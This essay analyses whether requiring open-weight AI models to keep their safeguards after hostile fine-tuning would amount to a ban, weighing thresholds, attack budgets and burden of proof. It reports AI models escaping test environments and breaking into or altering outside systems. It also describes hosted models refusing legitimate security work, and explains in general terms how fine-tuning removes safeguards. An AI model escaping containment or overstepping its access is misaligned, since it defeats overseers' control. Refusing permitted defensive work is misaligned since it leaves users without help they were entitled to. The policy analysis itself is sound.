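# Whether requiring tamper-resistant safeguards amounts to a ban on open-weight AI models

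## What a tamper-resistance requirement is, and what would make it a ban

A tamper-resistance requirement is a proposed rule about which AI models a developer may publish for anyone to download. Developers could publish a model above some level of dangerous ability only after showing that its safeguards, such as trained refusals to help build weapons, still work after capable people have tried to remove them. Less dangerous models would be exempt. Supporters point out that nobody can recall a published model. Critics reply that no current safeguard would pass, so the rule would in practice prohibit publishing the more dangerous models. Who is right depends partly on the evidence about safeguards and partly on what "ban" means. The meaning has to come first, because people in this dispute use the word in at least four ways.

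### Weights, fine-tuning and irreversible release

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the weights costs next to nothing. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The common label "open source" usually overstates what developers release, since most hold back the training data and training code.

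Most of the best-known commercial models run only on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or their own software, and receive the output. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the model itself, and can run it offline, keep confidential records on their own machines, study its internals, change it and share the changed version.

Changing an open-weight model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Fine-tuning also undoes safeguards. If a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests, a person with the weights can train it to comply, or add knowledge it lacked. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to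 thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also list other methods, such as pruning parts of the network or merging two models. Tampering is the general word for all of these.

Many hosted services use a separate program to screen questions and answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such external filters "can be trivially disabled". An open-weight model therefore has to rely on the safeguards inside its weights.

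A provider that hosts its model can also suspend access, monitor use, and replace the model with a repaired or earlier version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from the model over its hacking ability, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. After a fix, the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June and users regained access the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Casper and colleagues describe an earlier withdrawal, in April 2025, when outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is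 an open-weight model, with over three million downloads a month. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a file down, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove copies already on other people's disks. The publisher also can't monitor what people do with those copies or make anyone install a repaired version.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Because release is irreversible, the decision also has to account for techniques nobody has invented yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after release can raise a model's ability well above what its developer measured.

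Hosting a model does not guarantee that its safeguards will hold either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open-weight Llama-2. But a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, close the account or stop selling the service, and the publisher of weights can do none of these things. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues from this demonstration that restricting open weights does not address the deeper vulnerability.

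### The rule and its four parts

A complete tamper-resistance requirement has to settle a capability threshold (C), an attack budget (B), a pass mark (t) and who decides. With those in place it fits on one line:

> A developer may release model M if a(M) < C, or if a(M, B) ≤ t.

Here a(M) is M's dangerous ability in a worst-case evaluation, where the developer removes the safeguards by every means it has and measures what the model can then do. a(M, B) is the highest dangerous ability that an attack within budget B can draw out of the finished model. A model that meets the threshold condition, a(M) < C, needs no safeguards. A model that doesn't meet it has to meet the attack condition, a(M, B) ≤ t.

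The worst-case evaluation of a(M) matters because, if developers measured a(M) with refusals switched on, almost any well-behaved model would fall below C and nobody would run the attack test. Tse and colleagues also hold that the relevant ability is what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning.

**The capability threshold.** Large AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. Nearly all the published policies set them for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for offensive hacking, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. C is therefore several thresholds, one for each kind of danger. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the provider loses its other controls on release, but they acknowledge that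 nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold coherent but incomplete, because two equally capable models can warrant different treatment if people can already get a substitute for one of them.

A requirement that safeguards survive tampering is meaningful only if it specifies an attack budget, B, which sets out who is tampering and with what resources. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues use four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to actors with resources like a developer's own. They warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, after which ordinary users need no skill to use a model without them. B is therefore too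 small if it is based on the typical user's abilities and even one more capable person is willing to share a modified model.

The unit of measurement also matters. Researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a safeguard that withstood up to 10,000 steps and estimates that the computing for those steps would cost only about $200. The essay also identifies a ceiling for B. Once removing a safeguard costs more than training an equivalent model from scratch, an attacker will train the model instead, so further resistance adds no protection.

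The obvious choice is to set the pass mark, t, equal to C, the threshold below which anyone may publish a model freely. This allows a strong model to be as dangerous after an attack as the models just under the threshold. Setting t below C holds a safeguarded strong model to a stricter standard than an unsafeguarded weaker one. That looks inconsistent, though a regulator could defend it as a margin for error, because real attackers may do better than the testers did. A sensible test also has to check whether the attack damaged the model's general capabilities, since an attack that removes every refusal but leaves the model incoherent has not made it dangerous. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, defines tamper resistance as upholding safety constraints under hostile fine-tuning "while maintaining general capabilities", and tracks the model throughout the attack instead of only before and after.

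**The body that decides** could be the developer, an outside laboratory or a government office. At present the developer decides. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for open release, so one company can publish the kind of model that another would hold back as too dangerous.

The choice of body matters because nobody can compute "the worst attack within B", so testers can only try some attacks. Casper and colleagues note that an exhaustive search would take too much computing power, and that safeguards which hold against some attacks fail against others. A body that requires proof that no successful attack exists will never approve any model, while one that accepts a fixed list of attacks will eventually approve a model that fails against an attack that isn't on the list.

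### When the rule becomes a ban

A tamper-resistance requirement is a de facto ban when no model at or above C satisfies the attack condition. In symbols, a(M, B) > t for every M with a(M) ≥ C. At least one model must reach C, because otherwise the rule stops nobody. The definition also needs a date, since a rule that no model can satisfy in 2026 might be satisfiable in 2029. If even one model at or above C passes, the rule is not a de facto ban, though it may still be very strict.

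Some choices of B and t produce a ban however good the safeguards are. As B approaches the developer's full effort, a(M, B) rises towards a(M), which is at least C for these models. If t is below C, they will therefore all fail once B is large enough. Casper and colleagues argue similarly that, in practice, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this onerous. By contrast, if B is close to zero, any model that refuses harmful requests will pass, and the requirement is a formality.

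In an example with invented numbers, a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and C is 60. In the small attack, one skilled person has a weekend and $500 of computing. In the large attack, a specialist team has three months and $100,000.

| Invented model | Worst-case evaluation, a(M) | After the small attack | After the large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Birch | 75 | 35 | 55 |
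| Cedar | 90 | 70 | 88 |

All three models are above the threshold, so they all face the attack test. A regulator that chooses the large attack and a pass mark of 40 rejects them all, and if these are the only models above C, it has imposed a de facto ban. If it chooses the small attack instead and keeps the pass mark at 40, Alder and Birch pass, with 20 and 35, and only Cedar fails. The regulator could get the same result with the large attack and a pass mark of 60, which is equal to C.

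Neither the models nor their safeguards changed, so no one can check the claim that "a tamper-resistance requirement is a ban" until B and t are specified. Passing a lenient test also doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are adequate. If the people the regulator is worried about have $100,000 and three months, Birch's score of 35 after a weekend's work is not reassuring.

### Four claims that share a word

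The broadest claim, that the requirement bans all open weights, would be true only if the threshold C were at or near zero. If C is higher, developers can publish any model below it without safeguards.

A narrower claim is that the requirement bans open weights above C. This is the de facto ban just defined, and the serious argument is about this claim. To establish it, critics have to show from experimental results that no safeguard keeps a capable model at or below t against attacks within B.

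Others describe the requirement as a delay, because they expect that models above C, which fail now, will pass once safeguards improve. That is a forecast about research, and it needs evidence about the pace of that research. The approval procedure can also cause delay, even when there is no technical obstacle. The venture capitalist David Sacks predicted that a federal approval agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", in remarks quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) (a DMV is the American office that issues driving licences). More staff would shorten a queue but not a delay caused by a missing safeguard technique. A developer may find a long enough delay hard to tell from a ban. Bengio and colleagues estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a model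 held back for a year could be outdated by the time it was released.

Another objection is that some models can pass, but only rich companies can afford to build the safeguards, run the attacks and document the results. This is a complaint about competition, and public money or shared testing facilities might answer it. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim of a ban above C, because if no model can pass at any price, cost isn't what keeps small developers out.

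### What people are actually proposing

The full requirement, with all four parts, is mostly a proposal. Özcan and colleagues come close to it. They would have developers open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and they ask government safety institutes to work out the thresholds. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Beijing-linked group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, would reserve full release for models whose risk stays acceptable even in "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". This is effectively an attack condition, but they prefer an overall judgement to separate numerical tests, which leaves B and t unspecified.

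Much of the public dispute is about whether to prohibit open weights, not whether to require tamper resistance. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 235 corporate signatories. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights".

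Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he had already called in June for testing by "a qualified third party". The federal government's own voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should include them. The two camps were arguing about prohibition and testing, and neither had proposed a tamper-resistance rule.

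A testing rule becomes a tamper-resistance requirement if testers fine-tune the model before measuring it and a bad result blocks release. The Singapore Consensus holds that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include fine-tuning, so competent testing more or less requires it. Blocking release is a political choice, and Amodei's July reply does not specify what result should stop a model. Licensing could have the same effect if passing the attack test were a condition of the licence. A duty to keep control of a model could go further. A House bill of July 2026, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to suspend or shut them down. If that duty covered downloaded copies, no open-weight developer could meet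 it, however well its safeguards resisted tampering.

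## The case that the requirement would be a ban

Some advocates of open models argue that a safety rule nobody can meet is a prohibition, whatever its authors call it. Using the terms already defined, their argument at its strongest has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer may release a model at or above the capability threshold only if its safeguards keep it at or below the pass mark against every attack within the attack budget.
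2. No existing safeguard does that for any model at or above the threshold.
3. So no developer may lawfully release a model at or above the threshold.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 only restates the rule, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 2. That premise is a claim about evidence, and whether it is true depends on the attack budget and the pass mark.

A developer might comply without any durable safeguard. If it leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model may fall below the threshold even in a worst-case evaluation, which would make it exempt. This should work better for biology, where the hazardous knowledge is specialised, than for hacking, where finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The developer can also keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. At most, the argument shows that the requirement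 would ban publishing some weights, since people could still build and use the models.

Defenders of the rule can accept all three steps of this argument and still support the rule. If cheap tampering turns every model above the threshold into a competent helper for someone building a weapon, they want a rule that stops all of those models. To object to the rule because it would be a ban, critics must also argue that society would lose more from the ban than it would gain.

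### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Critics can also argue that a ban on a few exceptional models will become a ban on ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule applies to models that score 60 or higher on a 100-point scale of dangerous ability. The best open models score 50, mid-sized ones 40 and models small enough to run on a laptop 30, and each group gains 10 points a year. At first the rule covers no open models. After one year it covers the best ones, after two years the mid-sized ones too, and after three years the laptop models as well.

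A US export rule that covered model weights is a partial precedent. The Commerce Department began to rescind it in May 2025, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that current open-weight models already exceed the capabilities regulators had tried to restrict. More recently, Kimi K3 showed that open developers are not far behind proprietary ones. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Fable 5 had come out only five weeks earlier. Building websites isn't a dangerous ability, however, and Lawfare reported that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

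A regulator could raise the threshold as models improve, but that is hard to justify unless defences have improved too or the same help is already available elsewhere. Help with a weapon doesn't become less harmful when more models can give it. So critics are right that a fixed threshold will cover more models over time, but defenders can answer that more models will then be dangerous. Critics also assume that safeguards won't improve. If safeguards improve as quickly as models do, most of the models the rule covers could still be released.

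### Who argues this, and against what

The best-known critics object to prohibition, mandatory testing or a licensing agency. They do not mention tamper resistance, and their arguments apply only partly to a requirement for it.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, comes closest to making this case. On a podcast in August 2026, he attacked proposals for an industry-run regulator as a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" (FINRA is the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight). Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his fear that voluntary standards and pre-release tests will become law, that regulators will then demand the same standards of open and closed models, and that open models will end up "shut off" because they can't comply. Shortform's summary of the episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter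 Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), says he predicted bans "soon, though not in name".

Sacks makes the de facto ban argument about a different requirement. He argues that nobody can centrally monitor, roll back or withdraw an open model, which is enough to show that a duty to recall models would ban open ones. A law requiring safeguards that survive fine-tuning would be a ban only while premise 2 remained true, so applying his argument to that law still requires the experimental evidence.

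The most widely supported statement is the technology companies' open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Press accounts often credit it to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026), but Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. The letter began with 25 companies and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft. The signatories include Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

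The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They do not mention tamper resistance, testing thresholds or licences. But tying protections to demonstrated harms conflicts with a tamper-resistance requirement, which would stop a release before anyone had been harmed. The obvious reply is that waiting for a demonstrated harm makes sense for a product its maker can withdraw, and the signatories concede that published weights cannot be withdrawn.

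Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, made the sharpest attack on Anthropic, which had declined to sign. He summed up its position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He objects mainly to the company's call for a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that safety tests would find a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so a crackdown would hobble cheaper competitors without improving safety. That is a good point about misuse, but Amodei defends the crackdown mainly on the grounds of the military balance with authoritarian states, which tests of published models don't address.

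Masnick is milder on mandatory testing. He calls safety testing "obviously important" but warns that a legal mandate could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. He is objecting to the cost, not claiming that no model could pass.

Other critics speak in even more general terms. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, warns of policy action that could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". TechCentral.ie reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, speaking at a Paris trade fair, compared American restrictions to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." His statement doesn't resolve cases in which the only effective safety measure is to block the spread of a particular model.

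### What would be lost above the threshold

Defenders of the requirement reply that most open models would remain legal. Amodei's proposal, for instance, would exempt less capable models from testing. The open letter's signatories unintentionally lend this reply some support by recommending "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and smaller, specialised models everywhere else. A company that sorts invoices with a small open model would lose nothing. The reply is strongest in the rule's first years and weakens if the threshold stays fixed and no safeguard passes. It is also much more convincing for some benefits of open weights than for others.

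**Private and local use** would mostly survive the requirement. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised cybersecurity testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines rarely needs a model that could help design a pathogen. Security testers are the exception, because they need the ability that worries regulators.

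The effect on competition is harder to judge. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the letter, cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion that year. Those figures cover open models in general, but the rule would remove only those above the threshold. The loss would fall on customers who need a top model and would have to choose among a few hosted ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considers control by a single entity the biggest risk in AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and his company is returning to open releases. Amodei, however, argues in Fortune that open models only partly relieve the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing.

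Outside scrutiny is a larger loss. The letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Masnick adds that open-source developers have historically patched flaws faster than developers who relied on secrecy. The comparison with software holds for finding flaws but not for fixing them. Software users install patches to protect themselves from hackers, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to replace a working copy with one that refuses.

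Safety research would suffer in a similar way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Researchers could still work on models below the threshold, and developers could lend them stronger ones under contract, but neither is a full substitute. Findings from weaker models may not carry over to the dangerous ones, and a developer that chooses who gets access can exclude its critics. The rule might even slow work on the tamper resistance it requires, because that work needs many people trying to break the safeguards of capable models.

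Critics' best concrete example concerns defenders' access to strong models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted AI help to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial hosted models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems. Fortune reported that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a research environment.

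In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng took the episode as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Sacks made a similar point about Kimi K3, which he said had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this figure comes from one developer's account, not a benchmark.

The ban argument leaves out a problem shown by the Hugging Face case. GLM-5.2 was useful there because it would handle real attack commands. If it had the same refusals as the hosted models, in a form nobody could remove, it would have been as useless as they were. A tamper-resistant safeguard against hacking restricts defenders on their own machines as much as it restricts criminals. So even if premise 2 turned out to be false and strong models began to meet the requirement, defenders could lose some of what they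 value in open weights.

Another way to equip defenders is to give selected organisations access to a strong hosted model before anyone else has it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Roughly 50 Microsoft employees had access, and in April 2026 alone the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to ProPublica reporting that Techdirt carried. The engineers were trying to patch their code before attackers had a comparable model, and publishing the weights would have ended that head start. The weakness of this arrangement is that the provider chooses whom to protect. Hugging Face relied on ordinary commercial access and was refused.

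The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it made no claim about safeguards in open ones. A hacking case also doesn't settle the question for biology, where an attack may take far less time to prepare than a vaccine. Some supporters of release standards add that having no rule is the greater threat to open models. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* warns that "one misuse could end openness altogether", and proposes clear thresholds for open release partly to prevent that.

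### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading firms shape its regulation to their own advantage. Sacks wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He said on the podcast that governments lack the expertise to write technical standards, so the incumbents' staff and advisers will write them and choose standards that open models can't meet.

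A tamper-resistance requirement would be unusually open to this. Whoever sets the attack budget and the pass mark can decide in advance whether any open model passes, and a harsher test places no burden on a company that never publishes weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that one unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies ask the administration every few months to ban open-source models. Anthropic denies ever advocating such a ban, and a single anonymous account is weak evidence of a lobbying campaign.

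The other side has commercial motives as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. According to reporting quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that tighter restrictions would cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of these companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them. OpenAI, which would supposedly benefit from a ban, later signed the letter and has an open model of its own. Both sides' interests are irrelevant to whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, but they are a good reason to keep the companies concerned from setting the test.

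Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answers the charge of regulatory capture by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find compliance easier. This is a fair reply to the complaint about cost, and Amodei makes a related one when he says that the rules Anthropic has backed often exempt smaller firms. But Kahn's comparison doesn't answer the ban argument, because restaurants can pass a hygiene inspection, while under premise 2 no open model above the threshold can meet the requirement.

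Sacks would rely instead on published research, open standards and existing liability law. Liability is a weak substitute here because a court has to connect the harm to a model and a culprit, and the letter's signatories accept that modified versions are hard to trace.

### Are closed models held to a lower standard?

Safeguards on closed models also fail. People jailbreak the models, thieves may steal their weights, and customers can fine-tune away their refusals where the provider sells that service. MacCarthy adds that distillation can strip out a closed model's safety mechanisms. Critics see a double standard if a regulator requires an open model to withstand all this but lets a hosted one be sold without a comparable test. Sacks has nearly the opposite worry, that regulators will apply identical standards to both and consider that fair.

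Critics also use Anthropic's own words against it. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the company called the order disproportionate and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. The Next Web compared this argument with the open letter and found the same reasoning in both, that restricting one kind of capable model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules. How far that is true depends on who else, at home or abroad, would supply an equivalent model.

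Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that a closed model's developer can still repair or withdraw it after a failure. This is the best reply to the double-standard complaint, because it means a jailbreak of a hosted model can be serious and still be temporary. Different tests for open and closed models are therefore reasonable, provided that each test reflects the attacks its kind of model will actually face. MacCarthy thinks the risk that someone will remove a safeguard is no reason to omit it. Open models also don't always get the harsher treatment, since the voluntary federal review apparently excludes them.

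This reply doesn't answer the part of the complaint about theft. Once someone has stolen a closed model's weights, the provider can't monitor or withdraw that copy either, and only the safeguards inside the weights remain. Hostile people are certain to be able to get published weights, but there is only some probability, p, that they will get a closed model's weights. If p is one in ten, the expected harm from tampering with stolen weights is, other things being equal, a tenth of what it would be after publication, which is still too much to ignore for a very dangerous model. A consistent regulator would therefore require developers of closed models either to show that their security keeps p low or to put their models through the tampering test as well.

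## The case that developers should carry the burden of proof

Defenders of a tamper-resistance requirement can accept that no dangerous model would pass it today and still deny that the rule is at fault. If a weekend of fine-tuning makes every model above the threshold competent at helping someone build a weapon, they can say the problem lies with the models. A safety inspector who condemns every lift in a building because all the cables are frayed has not banned lifts. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will become too capable to release openly in any safe form. Withholding those models would leave most of the world without access to them, but Özcan and colleagues think this may prove the safest course.

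Safeguards may also fail a test because the testers had far more skill and money than the people the regulator worries about. The defenders' argument therefore depends on setting an attack budget that matches real attackers' resources and a pass mark that reflects real harm.

Even a well-designed test will often give an unclear result, because testers can try only some of the possible attacks. The burden of proof determines who loses when the result is unclear. If critics of a release carry it, the developer may publish the weights unless the critics show that the model is too dangerous. If the developer carries it, the weights stay private until the developer shows that the safeguards are good enough. Lawyers distinguish this burden from the duty to produce evidence and from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be, and people who agree on one of the three can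 disagree on the other two.

### Why the developer

A regulator that mistakenly blocks a release can allow it later, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, compares published weights to a published bioweapon "cookbook", which people can exploit indefinitely. The framework by Tse and colleagues has a "red zone" for models whose developers should suspend release. A developer that discovers only after release that its model belongs there can no longer do so, and must hope that hosting sites and defenders can limit the damage.

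This also makes it risky to wait for evidence of harm. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but they warned that the public might learn a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone had misused it.

Defenders add that the victims of an engineered pathogen would never have agreed to the risk, whereas a company that installs an unreliable model accepts some danger in return for some benefit. The Centre for Future Generations calls each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards, standards and society's defences improve substantially. At present the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that the release would not be substantially more dangerous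 than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

The public's lack of consent to open-weight releases is a good reason for a public body to take part in the decision, but it doesn't determine whether that body should allow a release when the evidence is unclear. The public didn't consent to hosted models either, or to going without whatever defences an open model might have provided.

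A more practical reason is that the developer knows more. Before release, only the developer has the weights, knows what went into the training data and can let anyone attack the safeguards. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court ruling on car emissions, wrote that the burden normally falls on the party that controls the relevant information. Developers who don't carry that burden may not test their models very thoroughly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were running rigorous safety evaluations. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published the following month, were an exception.

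But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so a company may be unable to tell whether its model's instructions would work. A government that puts the burden of proof on developers would therefore have to do part of the testing itself.

### How far the proponents go

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the strictest position on biology. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, and they call it "irresponsible" to release a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. They make no exception for models with durable safeguards, so their proposal is stricter than a tamper-resistance requirement, which would let a developer publish such a model if its safeguards held.

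Their general approach to safeguards is looser. They doubt that licensing would work for AI, because the best practices can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead have governments test safeguards and make developers "presumptively partially responsible" when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. This also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but the developer has to meet it in court, after the harm has happened. Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and few could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

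Some opponents of restrictions also support liability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes holding commercial distributors, cloud hosts and fine-tuning services liable for foreseeable harm from missing or defective safeguards. The EU directive it discusses exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a laboratory that only gave its weights away might not be liable.

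Dario Amodei asks for less than his critics suggest. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he agrees that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, but he rejects a categorical ban on them. He also rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese models, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He writes that whether open models are more dangerous, and whether anyone can reduce the danger, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

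That is a duty to produce evidence. Amodei doesn't say who should win when the evidence is inconclusive, which is what a burden of proof decides. His remarks on biology suggest caution. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. He also concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

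MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is clearer about what should follow a bad result: "a ban on dangerous AI models that have failed their assessments", enforced through hosting platforms and cloud companies. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of its test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests its predecessor faced. He compares his ban to gun control, which has improved public safety although some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because a file, unlike a gun, can be copied without limit. He also doesn't say that assessors must tamper with the model before judging it. If they tested only the safeguards as shipped, a model could pass and become dangerous an hour after release.

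Technical researchers come closest to asking for demonstrated tamper resistance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* states that responsible developers' safeguards should keep a model safe by default and also "when subjected to foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure". Tse and colleagues say worst-case evaluation under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before open release. They add that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should account for this uncertainty when they report the estimates and base later decisions on them. There is no consensus yet on such conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records proposals to hold some open-weight models to special requirements and others to give them special exemptions.

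### When the default decides the outcome

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the burden of proof matters. Let b be the benefit of publishing a model's weights, beyond the benefit of offering hosted access. Let H be the cost of a catastrophe that someone might cause with the weights, and p the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. On average, publishing does more good than harm if

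> b > p × H, which is the same as p < b / H.

If the benefit is $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1 in 500. Suppose that after months of testing, the evaluators can say only that the actual probability, p, is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50.

| | If p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
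| Expected harm, p × H | $0.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Net result of publishing | gain of $1.9 billion | loss of $18 billion |
| Net result of withholding | 0 | 0 |

Neither side can prove its case, because the range includes probabilities above and below 1 in 500. The outcome therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof. The developer publishes the weights if the critics carry it, and keeps them private if the developer does.

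The table also supports withholding the model by default. Withholding it wastes $1.9 billion if the low estimate is right, while publishing it costs $18 billion on average if the high estimate is right. Assuming for simplicity that one of the two estimates is correct, publishing is worthwhile only for someone who is more than about 90% sure of the low one.

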